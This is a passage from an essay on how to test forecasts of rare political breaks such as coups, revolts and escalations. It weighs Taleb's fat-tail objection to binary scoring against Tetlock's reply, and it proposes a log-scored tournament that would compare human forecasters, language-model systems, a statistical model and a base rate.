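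Alexander is hopeful about Freeciv for comparing kinds of forecast, since a model's weakness at "what if" questions in the game may carry over to the real world, even though the real world is harder. This is less convincing for revolts, because the game's civilisations follow fixed rules and have no citizens who hide their opinions until a crowd forms. Freeciv could still be a good test of structural breaks. Unlike in a real country, a researcher can change one hidden rule partway through, for example so that unhappy cities rebel three times as often, and count how many turns pass before each forecaster notices.

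### Taleb's objection

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks forecasters should not be scored on yes-or-no questions. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. The bet is consistent with the forecast because a fall, though less likely, could be enormous. Its expected payoff depends on the probability of each outcome multiplied by its size.

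For wars the difference can be huge. Suppose the chance of a war exceeding $x$ deaths falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. The average size of the wars that pass some threshold $K$ is then

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\,K.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1.5, wars with more than 1,000 deaths kill 3,000 people on average. If it is 1.15, a value Taleb uses in one illustration, they kill about 7,700. Two forecasters could agree on the chance of a war with more than 1,000 deaths and always get identical Brier scores, yet differ by a factor of about 2.5 in the death toll they expect. Taleb concludes that there is no typical "collapse" or "disaster" that a yes-or-no question could be about.

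Tetlock accepted part of this early on. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) wrote that yes-or-no questions capture most real risks poorly. But when Taleb and several co-authors later called superforecasting a "masquerade", Tetlock and colleagues replied that it was meant to improve intelligence analysts' judgements on questions that would soon have an answer, and never to measure extreme risks. They also argued that nobody can avoid judging probabilities. A government, for example, can't prepare for every imagined catastrophe, so it has to decide which ones are plausible enough to spend money on.

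Tetlock and colleagues seem right about that. In their example, a president who heard in late 2019 that the chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10% would have had reason to act without knowing how many people it would kill. For political breaks, though, they concede a lot. The tournament's question writers deliberately chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance. Tetlock and colleagues say there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and that no one had tested at what point this happens. The superforecasters' record is therefore mostly evidence about events in the 10% to 90% range, and few coups or revolts fall in that range until they are nearly under way.

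Taleb's objection is weakest for elections, which he lists among the true yes-or-no events, though he excludes their economic effects. It is strongest for escalations, where forecasters could be asked to give a full range of possible death tolls, as VIEWS does, and be graded with a threshold-weighted score.

### A test on the same breaks

A better test would draw its questions from a list of countries instead of from news stories. Every three months, the organisers would ask the same questions about each of about 190 countries: will there be a coup attempt, will mass protests force out the head of government, and will deadly conflict begin after ten years without it? Forecasters would also give a range for the death toll in the last question. A separate section could cover national elections, with a probability for every serious contender in every contest, so that the test includes favourites'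 wins as well as upsets.

Asking four coup questions a year about each of 190 countries would give 760 questions. At the historical rate of four attempts per hundred country-years, seven or eight attempts would occur each year, so each question would have about a 1% chance of a yes, like the questions A and B answered. Telling A and B apart would take four and a half years with the Brier score and less than two with the log score, or roughly twice as long if coups cluster within regions. The main comparison should therefore use the log score. Forecasts below 0.01% would not be allowed, because a single forecast of zero would make a forecaster's average log score infinitely bad if the attempt happened.

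Four kinds of forecaster would answer on the same day and from the same public information:

- **People.** Superforecasters and regional specialists would each take a random 40 countries. Ten forecasts per country means 1,900 forecasts a quarter, which is work for 48 people in each group.
- **Language-model systems.** Each would run with live search, once with market prices and other people's forecasts and once without, to separate its own insight from copying.
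- **A statistical model.** Mueller and Rauh's combination of conflict history and news text is a natural choice for conflict, and the same method could be trained on coups and protests.
- **A bare base rate.** The organisers would publish the rule in advance, for example the region's rate over the past twenty years, and a computer would apply it without any judgement.

A randomized experiment could test directly whether seeing base rates makes forecasters miss breaks. A randomly chosen half of the people, and half of the language models' runs, would see the base rate before answering. If seeing it made forecasts better for quiet countries but too low for countries with fresh signs of trouble, comparing the two halves' log scores would show how much accuracy was lost in the troubled countries. Existing tournaments can't be used to test this, because forecasters decide for themselves how much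 to use base rates.

Alongside the log score, the organisers would publish results for the hard cases alone and the number of attempts that occurred in the 20 countries each forecaster ranked riskiest each quarter. About 38 attempts should occur over five years. Picking 20 countries at random each quarter would catch about four of them, so a forecaster who caught 15 or 20 would clearly be doing better than chance.

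A second stage would measure how forecasters update their predictions. Before the test began, the organisers would fix a list of warning signs that a program could detect in local news, such as arrests of senior officers, a general strike, a nationwide block on social media or the loss of a major city. Whenever one appeared, every forecaster would have a day to forecast that country again, then update daily for a month. Each request would also include several quiet countries chosen at random, so that being asked about Nepal wouldn't be a clue that something had happened there.

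After a few years, the organisers could take all the cases with a warning sign, whether or not a break followed, and compare the number of breaks with the number the forecasts implied. For example, if there were 400 cases and the average forecast on the day after the sign was 2%, the forecasts would imply eight breaks. If there were 16, and they weren't all part of one regional wave, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because that many would occur less than 1% of the time if the forecasts were right. The forecasters would have relied too heavily on the past. If there were eight, the forecasts would have been correct, even if each break was a surprise.
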